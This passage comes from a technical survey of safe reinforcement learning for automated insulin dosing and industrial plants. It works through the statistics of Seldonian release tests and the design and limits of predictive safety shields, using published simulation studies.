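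The limit on severe lows should arguably be zero, which is the every-moment case. A log barrier can't start there because the logarithm of zero slack is undefined, and any positive uncertainty rules out certification by the formula above. Only the feasible-zone methods are designed for this kind of limit, and they need bounds on everything that might lower glucose, including unannounced exercise. A separate check on each dose can provide some of that protection without proving anything about the policy.

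The hardest condition to meet is knowing how fast harm can grow. Because responses to insulin vary so much, a designer may have to assume a pessimistic slope, which makes the certified dose increase much smaller. If each added unit might raise time below range by 2 points instead of 0.5, the first certified increase falls from 2 units to half a unit.

The proofs also assume that the system doesn't change, so that data from last month still describe it, but few people's insulin needs are likely to stay constant for the 271 days of round 4. Most of the proofs assume that the learner observes the full state, but the traits that determine a patient's response are hidden. The log-barrier analysis and the usual ways of estimating updates for constrained policy optimization both require the policy to keep some randomness in its choices, which for insulin means deliberately varying the dose.

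Cautious certified steps are therefore plausible for a few slow settings, such as one patient's basal rate or carbohydrate ratio, with weeks of data between changes. They are much less suited to a neural network that chooses a dose every five minutes. The network has too many parameters for SafeOpt, the theoretical bounds are too loose, and it could encounter thousands of situations before anyone has enough data to certify its next version.

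Industrial plants meet some of the conditions more easily. Engineers often know the equations that govern a process, operators can sometimes make small deliberate changes, and there is room between normal operation and an alarm limit. An orderly shutdown can serve as Moldovan and Abbeel's home state, as long as the plant can reach it safely from wherever the learner has taken it.

The difficulty returns when the harm is slow, as with filter wear at the drinking-water plant. A learner that certified a new step there every day from the pressure readings could approve dozens of increases before the first sign of damage. The designer has to either space the steps as many months apart as the damage takes to show or cap the total amount of chemical in advance.

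## Testing a new policy before it is released

When designers can't rely on the update rule to keep every version of a policy within its limits, they can test each version before releasing it. The learner can produce a candidate policy by any method, but the baseline policy stays in use until data show, with a stated confidence, that the candidate meets the limit. Because the guarantee comes from the test, it applies to both a large neural network and a calculator with two settings.

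### Choosing on one part of the data, testing on the rest

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, built a learning algorithm around such a test. The user sets a minimum performance and a limit, δ, on the probability of releasing a policy that falls below it. The algorithm uses a fifth of the records to choose one candidate policy. From the rest it computes a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance, using importance weighting because the records come from other policies. If the bound reaches the minimum, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the old policy stays in use.

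This version protects only the reward, so a policy that gains time in range at the price of more lows could pass. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the method to any harm that the user can measure. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*. The requirement is:

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

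Here D is the data, a(D) is the policy that the algorithm returns, and g measures harm and is positive when the harm is unacceptable. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Split the records into two parts.
2. Use one part to choose a candidate that should perform well and is likely to pass the test.
3. Use the other part to compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's harm.
4. Release the candidate if the bound is at or below zero, and otherwise return "no solution found".

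The user has to recognise harm in a record but doesn't need to know which policies cause it.

Setting δ to 5% limits the chance that one run of the procedure releases a harmful policy, but the chance that a released policy is harmful can be much higher. Suppose a poor learner proposes 100 candidates, 90 of them harmful, and each is tested on its own fresh data. Four or five of the harmful ones could pass by luck. If half of the ten good ones also pass, about half of the released policies are harmful, even though every test was valid.

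Several statistical methods can produce the confidence bound. A concentration inequality requires almost no assumptions about the data but needs a lot of data. Student's t-test assumes that the sample average follows a bell curve, and the bootstrap estimates the spread of that average by resampling the records, here 2,000 times. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh compared the three on skewed artificial data with an allowed error rate of 5%. In 100,000 trials at each sample size, the concentration inequality never made an error, and the bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5%. The t-test was too conservative with small samples, but its error rate approached 5% as the samples grew.

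A small sample usually misses the few very high values in the artificial data, so it underestimates the average. This is harmless for a lower bound on performance but dangerous for an upper bound on harm, because the days that the sample misses are the worst ones.

### The insulin experiment

Thomas and colleagues tested the method on an adult in the UVA/Padova simulator who ate three meals a day of random size at random times. A calculator set the mealtime dose from a carbohydrate ratio and a correction factor, without subtracting insulin still active from earlier doses. The initial policy drew both settings at random each day, with the ratio between 8.5 and 11 and the factor between 10 and 15. The algorithm could replace these ranges with any of 27 narrower pairs of ranges, each covering a quarter of the original area. The new policy was required not to increase low glucose, with δ set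 to 5%.

With so few candidates, the team tested all 27 on the same records instead of splitting the data. It divided the 5% among 28 bounds (one for each candidate and one for the initial policy), which left about 0.18% for each. The bounds came from t-tests, so the team calls the algorithm "quasi-Seldonian", meaning that it relies on a reasonable but false assumption. The algorithm returned the candidate with the best predicted reward among those that passed.

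The team repeated the experiment 200 times and compared the results with an ordinary algorithm that returned the candidate with the best predicted reward. The ordinary algorithm often increased low glucose, even though its reward penalised lows, and it needed about 75 days of data before 95% of its choices were safe. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm sometimes released a policy after only a month of data, did so frequently from about 75 days, and always did by about 180 days. None of the policies it released increased low glucose, and requiring a test added little delay in this experiment.

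The test needed little data largely because of its design. Each candidate covered a quarter of the original range, so importance weighting became a plain average over the days when the random settings fell inside that quarter. With 75 days of data, about 19 counted for each candidate. The team also used a model of a different simulated patient to reduce the noise. Without that model, harmful releases were more frequent but still well under 5%.

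The test protected the patient from the release of a bad policy, but not from bad settings on the days when the data were collected, which are part of a live patient's treatment. A ratio of 8.5 with a factor of 10, at one corner of the initial range, caused frequent hypoglycaemia, and the initial policy kept drawing settings near it. Keeping the settings fixed would have given the algorithm no information about other settings.

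The limit was also relative to the patient's starting level. The simulated adult began with 1.02% of the time at or below 70 mg/dL, but the same rule would allow a patient who starts at 8% to stay there. The rule also did not protect against high glucose, which rose. When the team made time above 180 mg/dL the constraint instead, the algorithm returned "no solution found" in all 32 runs. This was correct because every candidate would have either raised high glucose or lowered the reward.

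Researchers have since used the design outside medicine. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies it to harmful answers from language models, and *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) applies it to agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The insulin experiment's designers describe it as a proof of principle. Their simulated patient never exercised, and they advise against using the algorithm in a clinic as it stands.

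### Counting weeks without a severe event

The insulin experiment limited an average. Severe events, such as a low that leaves a patient unconscious, are much rarer, and a good test may record none at all. If the chance of a severe event in one patient-week is p and the weeks are independent, the probability of n weeks without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

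upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 50 weeks without a severe event, the upper bound on the weekly rate is 5.8%, and after 100 weeks it is 3.0%. Showing that the rate is under 1% takes 299 event-free weeks. Even 1% is a loose standard, because it means about one severe event per patient every two years.

| Weekly rate to rule out | Error allowance | Event-free weeks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
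| 1% | 1% | 459 |
| 0.2% | 5% | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 4,603 |

Ruling out rarer harm lengthens a test more than raising confidence does. Cutting the allowed chance of error to a fifth adds about half to the number of weeks needed, while cutting the harm rate to be ruled out to a fifth multiplies the number of weeks by five.

The same formula applies to the insulin experiment. With no harmful releases in 200 runs at a given amount of data, the 95% upper bound on the probability of a harmful release is 1.5%, below the 5% allowance. The team also ran 32 trials on each of ten simulated adults. Even with no harmful releases in 32 trials, the upper bound is 8.9%, so no single adult's results could confirm the 5% guarantee.

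A good policy can fail a test that allows no events. If its true event rate is 0.1% a week, a tenth of the allowed rate, it still has a 26% chance of at least one event in 299 weeks. A test that allows one event needs 473 weeks. The test's designers have to choose how many events to allow before it starts, because extending a test after an event gives a bad policy an extra chance to pass.

These weeks of data must also come from people using the new policy. The first of them receive its doses before the evidence exists, so the test needs close supervision and a baseline policy to return to. Estimates from old records don't expose anyone to the new policy, but they are much less certain.

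### Sharing the allowance across versions

A live learner produces a succession of candidate policies, and each test is another chance to release a harmful one. If each test has up to a δ chance of doing so, the total chance over k tests can reach kδ. Five tests at 5% can add up to 25%. The 2015 paper misprinted this bound as 2δ regardless of the number of tests. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the error.

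If five versions share a total of 5% equally, each has 1% and needs 459 event-free weeks, or 2,295 in all. A hundred patients can provide 459 weeks of data in under five weeks, but one patient would take almost nine years. Versions that fail still use up their share, because they had a chance to pass by luck. Even if all five versions have a true event rate of only 0.1%, the chance that all five pass is about 10%.

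Designers who don't know how many versions to expect can halve the share each time, giving 2.5% to the first test, 1.25% to the next and so on. The total never exceeds 5%. The first test then needs 368 weeks, the fifth 643 and the tenth 988. Thomas and colleagues suggest that confidence sequences, whose bounds stay valid however often they are checked, could limit the total error over an unlimited number of runs, but they leave designing such an algorithm to future work.

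Fewer releases also make the allowance go further. Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, choose the dates of updates before anyone has seen the candidates. Their method uses past learning runs to estimate how often a later version turns out worse than an earlier one. It then finds the schedule with the highest average benefit that keeps the expected number of harmful updates within a budget. In their approximate model, the chance that an update is harmful after a wait of h periods is:

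Φ( −(μ ÷ σ) × √h )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and μ ÷ σ is the ratio of the typical improvement per period to its random variation. Each period adds one patient's record. With a ratio of 0.25, limiting the chance of harm to 5% requires waiting about 43 periods, limiting it to 1% requires about 87, and limiting it to 0.1% requires about 153. Doubling the ratio cuts each wait to a quarter, so clear improvements justify frequent updates.

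In this model, an update is harmful if it lowers the average benefit, so the finding that extra safety requires only a modest sacrifice doesn't apply to rare severe events. The model also assumes that releasing a policy doesn't affect the data from which later versions learn. Zhou and colleagues tried the method on records from a stroke trial, where that assumption is easier to accept than for a system that keeps learning while in use.

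### Many weeks from a few patients

The count of 299 is valid only if the weeks are independent, but weeks from the same patient resemble each other. Suppose that a tenth of patients are very sensitive to insulin and have a severe low in 10% of their weeks, while the others never have one. The average rate is 1%. If 300 patients each contribute one week, the chance of seeing no severe lows is about 5%, as calculated for independent weeks. If six patients each contribute 50 weeks, the chance is 53%, because a group of six often includes no sensitive patients.

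A common approximation for the number of independent weeks that such data are worth is:

effective weeks = total weeks ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Each patient contributes m weeks, and ρ is the correlation between weeks from the same patient. With 23 patients, 13 weeks each and a correlation of 0.2, the 299 weeks provide as much information as about 88 independent weeks, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 3.3%. Following the same patients for longer helps less and less, because at this correlation one patient can never provide more information than five independent weeks.

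For a policy that will treat only one person, the right data are weekly records from that person. But the weeks are still not independent, because an illness or a holiday affects several in a row. The same difficulty arises with industrial plants, since an operator usually has just one plant of a given design, and collecting 299 weeks of data from it takes almost six years.

### How a valid test can mislead

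If a team keeps adjusting a failed candidate and retesting it on the same records, a harmful policy will eventually pass by luck. If the 27 insulin candidates had all been slightly harmful and each had faced an uncorrected 5% test, the chance that at least one passed could have been about 75%, treating the tests as independent. Choosing the best of 200 models on the test patients, as the GLUCOSE team did, has a similar effect. *SNPL* (2025) describes a way to choose and test a policy on the same data by adding random noise to the selection and widening the confidence bounds to match. Its guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

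*Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) tests several candidate policies at once and limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of harmful policies among those that pass. This guarantee is weaker than a limit on the chance of releasing any harmful policy. If the limit is 5% and 20 policies pass, one of them may well be harmful.

Records made under another policy can make the sample look much larger than it is. An event-free week under the baseline policy counts directly only if the new policy would have given the same doses all week. If the two policies agree on 90% of mealtime doses, and agreement is independent from meal to meal, only 11% of weeks with 21 meals meet that condition. A set of 299 event-free weeks then contains about 33 usable ones, which puts the upper bound on the weekly event rate at 8.7%. Patients may also have been unusually stable in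 those weeks, as were the patients whose doses matched GLUCOSE's.

The future may not resemble the test period. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh state that their guarantees are only approximate if the system changes, which it has more time to do when a test takes years. *InvEvolve* (2026), on warehouse stock control, raises the improvement required for release by a margin equal to the largest mismatch expected between replayed records and real use. If the lower bound on a candidate's improvement is 0.3 points but the margin is 0.5, the baseline stays in use. The margin is itself an estimate, and it can be too small if a new insulin or raw material causes a larger mismatch than any in the records.

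Some conditions will be missing from the sample. If one week in 500 includes a stomach illness that makes an ordinary dose dangerous, a sample of 299 weeks has a 55% chance of containing none. Observing one such week without harm adds little evidence, because the upper bound on the risk of harm in those weeks is still 95%. Testers can simulate rare conditions, but the result then depends on the simulator's accuracy.

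Finally, the test may measure something other than the harm that matters. In the insulin experiment, "low blood glucose" was the day's average of a score given to each minute, which was (108 − glucose)² ÷ 1,623 below 108 mg/dL and zero otherwise. Two minutes at 70 mg/dL add 1.78 points to the day's total and one minute at 54 adds 1.80, so a policy could replace many mild lows with half as many serious ones and barely change the average. There was no clear sign of this in the simulation, where time at or below 70 mg/dL also fell, but the confidence bound does not rule it out.

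### Whether testing makes learning too slow

The main objection to requiring proof before release is that it harms patients by keeping them on a mediocre treatment when a better one exists. There is evidence for this objection, since Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh acknowledge that their 2015 algorithms tend to need more data than ordinary ones. An older method with a safety proof needed more trial runs to make one change than their whole experiment contained. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) compared its own method with the 2015 one, which it ran at confidence levels of 10% and even zero. This suggests that at 95% the 2015 method would seldom have released anything.

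One option is to make smaller changes. The 2015 method can mix the candidate with the old policy; at α = 0.1, the candidate makes a tenth of the decisions. Records then stay more relevant, and a mistake does less damage. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) lets the candidate leave some cases to the baseline and tests the combination. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses data from a policy known to be safe to determine how far an untested one may depart from it. This method can restrain a policy that somebody else trained, though its designers note that Seldonian-style high-probability bounds protect better against the worst outcomes.

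Small changes bring small benefits, which take more data to detect. If the noise stays the same, halving an improvement quadruples the data needed. Designers can instead accept a slight worsening at each step, but ten steps that each permit 0.5 points more time below range could add 5 points. Comparing every version with the original baseline rather than the previous one prevents this drift. Better estimators also help. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) combines importance weights with a learned model, which allowed the test to accept larger changes in a toy driving task.

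Pooling patients is the fastest way to collect weeks of data, but the result describes the average patient. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) describes a treatment that helps 60% of a group and harms 40%. A rule based on the average would give it to everyone. The paper's method instead limits the share of people harmed. That share is hard to estimate because nobody can observe how the same person would have done on the other treatment at the same time.

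Informative priors let designers count earlier evidence. If they treat 150 event-free weeks on a similar version as if the new version had produced them, the new test needs only 149 more to reach 299. But if the versions differ and the new one has a true event rate of 1% per week, its chance of passing is 22% instead of 5%. A prior is therefore safest for a small change to a well-understood setting, where learning offers the least improvement.

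Milder events can give an earlier warning because they happen more often. Thomas and colleagues found that their graded measure of low glucose needed less data than the share of time at or below 70 mg/dL, probably because more readings contributed to it. Suppose one severe low occurs for every 50 mild ones, so a severe rate of 1% a week corresponds to 0.5 mild lows a week. If the lows are independent, six mild lows in 24 weeks would put the upper bound on the mild rate just below 0.5 a week. Showing that the severe rate is below 1% a week by counting severe events directly would take 299 weeks.

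This shortcut fails if the new policy changes the ratio of mild to severe events. A policy that gives fewer but larger corrections might cause 0.25 mild lows a week and one severe low for every ten mild ones. It would pass the test despite a severe-low rate of 2.5% a week. Plants can use alarms as early warnings of trips in the same way, as long as the new policy doesn't make an alarm more likely to end in a trip. Frequent mild events are therefore a good reason to stop a test early, but a low rate of them is only weak evidence that a policy is safe to release.

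## Checking each dose before it is given

A policy that has passed a release test can still choose a bad dose in a situation the test never included. A shield between the policy and the pump blocks or changes such a dose before the patient receives it. The shield can be as simple as a maximum dose or as elaborate as a model that forecasts glucose for every dose the policy might give.

### Caps, active insulin and suspension

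A cap on each dose stops gross errors, such as giving 30 units instead of 3, but it doesn't stop ordinary doses from building up. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) describes a controller that chooses between 0 and 3 units every three minutes, with a short pause after each dose and a limit on insulin on board (insulin from earlier doses that is still active).

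The limit on insulin on board works as follows:

largest permitted dose = max( 0, limit − insulin on board )

In the invented example of stacked doses, the naive policy gave 4.1 units in three hours and lowered glucose to 36 mg/dL. With a limit of 2 units of insulin on board, it could still have given the first 2 units at 14:00, but only 0.5 units instead of 1.5 at 15:00. It would have given 3.2 units in total, and glucose would have settled at 72 mg/dL. The limit has to suit the person's sensitivity to insulin.

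Suspension stops insulin when glucose falls to a threshold. That afternoon, suspension at 80 mg/dL would have changed nothing, because the policy had already stopped dosing at 17:00, when the reading was 104 mg/dL. Stopping the background insulin as well would have helped only slowly, since insulin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect.

A forecast can catch the problem earlier if it extends far enough ahead. Suppose a shield blocks any dose it predicts will take glucose below 80 mg/dL. With a 30-minute forecast, it would have allowed every dose that afternoon. With a two-hour forecast, it would have blocked the 0.6 units at 16:00, but by then glucose was already on course to fall to 60 without them. The 1.5 units at 15:00 caused most of the drop, and the shield would have needed a forecast of about three hours to block them.

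### Eight algorithms on unseen patients

Kwon and colleagues tested whether a policy that learns to respect safety limits on one simulated patient still respects them on another. Their policies recommended insulin boluses and food every five minutes, while background insulin stayed fixed. The simulator covered type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes with a pump and type 2 diabetes without one, each in children, adolescents and adults.

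In each of these nine groups, the team trained eight algorithms on one patient for 5 million steps, equivalent to nearly 48 years of treatment. It then stopped training and ran the learned policies for seven days on the group's other nine patients.

All eight algorithms maximise reward under a limit on expected cost. PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag and RCPO penalise the cost, CPO and FOCOPS build the limit into each update, and PCPO and CUP make an update and then project it back towards the limit. CRPO alternates between raising the reward and lowering the cost. The table shows time in range without the team's predictive shield, then the change in percentage points when the team added it.

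| Algorithm | Training patients (%) | Unseen patients (%) | Shield, type 1 | Shield, type 2 with pump | Shield, type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3 | 75.2 | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
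| TRPO-Lag | 82.8 | 74.4 | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

Seven of the algorithms kept time in range above 80% and mean Kovatchev risk below 5 on the patients used for training. On unseen patients, none of the seven met either threshold, and their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. PCPO had already failed on its training patients, so its results are of little use for judging generalisation.

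The drop occurred even though the simulator itself blocked any bolus when glucose was below 70 mg/dL, within an hour of the previous bolus, or after the eighth bolus of the day.

Some of the drop may have occurred because the test patients are harder to control than the first patient in each group. The team did not check this by training policies on the test patients. Training on one patient is also a severe test, which the team chose because data from real patients are scarce. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a limit learned on one patient will hold for another.

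### How the predictive shield works

The shield adjusts the policy's probabilities for each combination of bolus and food. What it does depends on the current reading:

- Below 60 mg/dL, it strongly favours 15 grams of carbohydrate and penalises all boluses, whatever the forecast.
- From 60 to just under 80, it makes no forecast check.
- From 80 upwards, it takes the boluses that the policy is most likely to choose, pairs each with every available amount of food, and forecasts glucose over the next two hours. It penalises any pair with a forecast below 80 or above an upper threshold, which is somewhat under 180.

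Between 70 and 180 mg/dL, a further rule penalises all but the two lowest bolus levels.

The forecasts come from a neural network that has learned a set of typical glucose responses. For each new patient, it finds the mixture of these responses that best fits some of the patient's own data, without retraining the network. This fitting reduced the average error by only 1 to 10%, depending on the group. The network's inputs include the time and size of the next scheduled meal, and Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals could make the forecasts invalid.

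In type 2 diabetes with a pump, the shield raised PPO-Lag's time in range by 14 percentage points, to 93%, and CPO's by almost as much, to 95%. In type 1 diabetes, six of the eight algorithms gained between 3 and 8 points. The shield barely helped PCPO because it can only reweight the doses a policy proposes, and PCPO's were mostly poor.

Without a pump, shielding raised average time in range for every algorithm, but it also made glucose more variable for three of them. PPO-Lag's coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, rose by 4.4 percentage points. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to rescue carbohydrate, which raises glucose suddenly, and consider it an acceptable trade-off for fewer episodes of low glucose.

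The team also tried a shield made only of fixed rules. When glucose was below 70 mg/dL, it forced the patient to eat and blocked insulin. When glucose was below 100 and falling, it blocked boluses. Above 250, it forced a correction dose if less than 2 units of insulin were still active in the body, and it used the same 2-unit limit for a 24-kilogram child and a 111-kilogram adult. The corrections could push glucose too low, the forced carbohydrate then raised it again, and the cycle repeated. In type 1 diabetes, this shield cut PPO-Lag's time in range from 79% to 73% and raised its rate of high-glucose events from 2% to 14%.

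But the rule-based shield had a lower rate of low-glucose events than the predictive one in 21 of the 24 combinations of algorithm and diabetes type. With CPO in type 1 diabetes, the rates were 12.4% with no shield, 5.5% with the predictive shield and 1.8% with the rules. The study's conclusion in favor of the predictive shield therefore depends partly on how lows are weighted against highs. Its overall risk score is Kovatchev's index, which assigns slightly more risk to a glucose level of 250 mg/dL than to one of 54. A designer whose first concern is severe lows could reasonably keep the rules that block insulin and drop the one that forces corrections.

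Another test varied how many of the recommendations simulated patients followed. With the shield, PPO-Lag kept patients in range 84% of the time when they followed all the recommendations, 82% when they followed three-quarters and 81% when they followed half. These figures may be slightly too high, because the team tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the highest time in range.

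### Deriving the margin

The threshold of 80 is 10 mg/dL above the clinical limit of 70, to allow for forecast errors. Kwon and colleagues prove what such a margin can guarantee. Let Ĝ(t) be the forecast for time t after a given dose, G(t) the glucose that actually follows, and ε the margin. The proof assumes that the forecast seldom overstates glucose by more than ε at any time in the next two hours:

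Pr( Ĝ(t) − G(t) ≤ ε at every t ) ≥ 1 − α

The shield permits the dose only if the forecast never falls below 70 + ε:

Ĝ(t) ≥ 70 + ε at every t

Whenever the forecast error stays within the margin, the true glucose is at least the forecast minus ε:

G(t) ≥ Ĝ(t) − ε ≥ (70 + ε) − ε = 70

The safety check permits a dose only if predicted glucose is at least 70 + ε mg/dL. The prediction is at most ε too high with probability at least 1 − α, so a permitted dose keeps glucose at 70 or above with at least that probability. By the same argument, predicted glucose must be at most 180 − ε to keep actual glucose at 180 or below.

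The guarantee covers one decision. With α = 0.01 and 288 decisions a day, the expected number of failed forecasts is up to 2.88 a day. Successive two-hour forecasts overlap, so the failures would come in clusters and affect fewer separate occasions. To keep the daily chance of any failure below 1% without assuming independence, the designer needs:

288 × α ≤ 0.01, so α ≤ 0.000035

Verifying a rate that low would take almost 20 years of data from one patient. By the formula for event-free weeks, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.000035 requires about 86,000 independent forecasts without a failure, and a day has only 12 separate two-hour periods to forecast.

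Counting only boluses makes the task easier. With at most eight a day, α can be as high as 0.00125, which takes about 300 days to verify if all eight are given each day and are independent. But that bound doesn't cover lows that develop when the policy gives no bolus, such as those caused by exercise.

### Whether 10 mg/dL is enough

Kwon and colleagues set the margin at 10 mg/dL, roughly twice their model's typical forecast error, which was 4.42 mg/dL in their main accuracy test. If errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with that spread, a forecast for any single moment overstates glucose by more than the margin about 1.2% of the time. A two-hour forecast would fail more often, because an error that large at any moment would make the whole forecast fail.

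The forecasts were much worse on unseen patients. The average absolute error was about 8 mg/dL in adults with type 2 diabetes, 13 in adults with type 1 and 30 in children with type 1. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a margin of 10 mg/dL would have about a 27% chance of failing at any given moment in adults with type 1 and a 39% chance in the children.

Reducing that failure rate to 1% would require a margin of about 37 mg/dL for the type 1 adults, which would put the lower threshold at 107 mg/dL. The children would need a margin of 87 mg/dL, so no dose could pass, because its forecast would have to stay both above 157 and below 93. A larger margin can therefore make up for moderate forecast errors, but only a better forecast would help these children.

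Measuring α as an average is also a problem, because the proof requires the failure rate to hold for each dose in each situation, while a test gives a rate over many doses and situations. Dangerous doses pass the check when the forecast is too high, so failures can be concentrated among the permitted doses. If 1% of all forecasts fail and the shield permits only a tenth of the doses, as many as one in ten permitted doses could lead to a low.

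### Penalised doses can still get through

The theorem applies to a shield that excludes every dose that fails the check, but the one in the experiments only makes such doses less likely. It subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of a flagged dose's probability and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. For a choice between one flagged dose and one permitted dose, this gives:

new odds of the flagged dose = old odds × e^(−penalty)

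| Policy's original probability of the flagged dose | After a penalty of 5 | After a penalty of 10 | After a penalty of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67% | 0.005% | 0.00003% |
| 90% | 5.7% | 0.04% | 0.0003% |
| 99.9% | 87% | 4.3% | 0.03% |

The more strongly the policy favours a bad dose, the less the penalty helps. If q is the probability that the policy still chooses a flagged dose, or one that the shield never checked, the bound on the chance of a low becomes α + q. With a penalty of 5 and a policy that would otherwise choose a flagged dose 90% of the time, q alone is 5.7%, far more than an α of 1%. The team chose the penalty for each algorithm by validation performance, which doesn't set a limit on q.

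Another gap is that the shield forecasts outcomes only for the boluses that the policy is most likely to choose. If it flags all of them, the equal penalties leave their relative probabilities unchanged and make the policy more likely to choose an unchecked dose. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers only the checked doses.

As published, the rule can also flag every checked dose because the forecast period includes the current reading. If glucose is already 250 mg/dL, no dose can keep the maximum below 180. Unless the code handles the current reading differently, a well-judged correction then gets the same penalty as an excessive one, just when the patient needs a large dose. Below 80, every dose would fail for the same reason. The team switched the check off there because it repeatedly led to recommendations for unnecessary carbohydrate, so the guarantee doesn't apply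 between 60 and 80 mg/dL either.

A stricter shield could exclude every bolus that it has not checked or that fails the lower threshold, and always keep zero insulin as an option. That would restore the theorem's condition except when glucose would fall too low even with no more insulin, in which case the patient needs food or help rather than a different dose.

### Pairing a learner with a forecast or a correction rule

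Other recent designs change the dose instead of adjusting the policy's probabilities. Liu and colleagues' controller forecasts glucose for the next 30 minutes, then tests both a weighted average of the forecast that counts the near future most and the overall rate of fall. If the proposed dose fails, the controller searches for a smaller one, choosing the largest that passes, and gives nothing if none does.

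The safety margin comes from conformal calibration, which uses the errors of past forecasts. With 1,000 past errors, for example, the margin for an α of 1% is roughly the tenth-largest error. This works without assuming that errors follow a bell curve, but it requires future errors to resemble past ones. A useful margin for a very small α also requires a lot of data. An α of 0.000035 needs more than 28,000 past errors.

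The weighted average can hide a low at the end of the forecast. If the forecast values are 110, 95, 80 and 65 mg/dL with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 95 mg/dL. The test on the rate of fall may catch this, depending on its threshold. The controller also skips the forecast check when glucose is high and rising, which is when it is likely to give its largest doses, although the limits on insulin on board and late-night doses still apply.

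In simulated adults, this controller kept glucose in range 83.8% of the time, compared with 77.6% for a conventional controller, but glucose was below 70 mg/dL 8.8% of the time, more than twice the consensus limit. The abstract gives a higher time in range, 87.9%. For an adult not used in training, the text compares the controller's result with a different adult's figures. The results table shows that the conventional controller kept the adult actually tested in range 89.3% of the time, about the same as this controller's 88.9%, though with more lows (10.0% against 3.8%).

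*A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* combines reinforcement learning with model predictive control. This conventional method simulates several sequences of future doses, gives the first dose of the best sequence, and repeats the process at the next reading. The forecast model learns from the same simulated patient as the policy. Once the model's error falls below 15 mg/dL, the system simulates 30 sequences of six doses, each sequence covering 30 minutes. It discards any sequence that leads to low blood glucose and selects the one with the highest reward from the rest. The paper gives the cut-off for low blood glucose as 54 mg/dL in one place and 70 mg/dL in another.

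Until the error drops below 15 mg/dL, nothing screens the doses. The policy is least trained during that period, so a live patient would have the least protection when learning is riskiest. Fixed caps could limit the doses during this period because they don't need a trained model.

If every sequence fails, a safety controller multiplies the policy's dose by a coefficient:

coefficient = (current glucose ÷ 112.5) × (current glucose ÷ previous glucose)²

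The system lowers the coefficient further at night and sets it to zero when glucose is below 54 mg/dL. But the formula can raise a dose when it should lower the dose. Suppose glucose is 140 mg/dL in the daytime and falling fast enough to reach 70 in half an hour. The previous reading, five minutes earlier, was about 152, so the coefficient is 1.244 × 0.852, or 1.06. The patient therefore gets 6% more insulin than the policy proposed.

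In simulated adults, the combined system raised time in range from 70.0% to 72.5%, compared with 69.9% for standard treatment. Time below range was also higher, at 1.5% compared with 0.9%. In simulated children, the system performed worse than standard treatment. In one adult's test with random snacks, the paper lists 20.6% of the time as below range. That would be alarming, but the paper may have swapped the labels for low and high glucose, since snacks raise glucose.

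The coefficient comes from an earlier paper by Zhao, Chaw and colleagues, *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* (2025). Their controller applies it to every dose, makes no forecast and stops insulin when glucose is below 80 mg/dL. At 16:00 on the invented afternoon, when the right dose was zero, the coefficient would have increased the naive policy's dose by about 24%, because glucose was still well above 112.5 mg/dL and falling only slowly. In testing, their own policy never gave more than 0.52 units at a time, which limits the harm from such an increase.

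| Design | Forecast | What happens to a dose that fails | Time in range | Time below range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 30 minutes | The system reduces it until it passes, or gives nothing | 83.8% (mean, adults) | 8.8% |
| *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* | 30 minutes | The system picks another sequence, or multiplies the dose by a coefficient | 72.5% (adults) | 1.5% |
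| Zhao and colleagues | None | No pass or fail: the coefficient changes every dose | 87.5% (median, all ages) | 0.75% |

All of these results come from simulations, and they can't be used to rank the designs because the patients, meals and training differed. Still, the design without a forecast had the fewest lows. Zhao and colleagues trained a separate policy for each patient over more than 4,000 simulated days, which may explain more of the result than the coefficient does. Their published comparisons do not show how the trained policies perform without the coefficient.

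### What a learner misses behind a shield

A shield changes the data a live learner trains on. Suppose the policy proposes 3 units of insulin when glucose is 100 mg/dL, the shield gives none, and glucose stays at 100. If the system records this outcome under the proposed dose, the learner will associate 3 units with a good outcome and propose them more often, and the patient's safety will depend on the shield blocking that dose every time.

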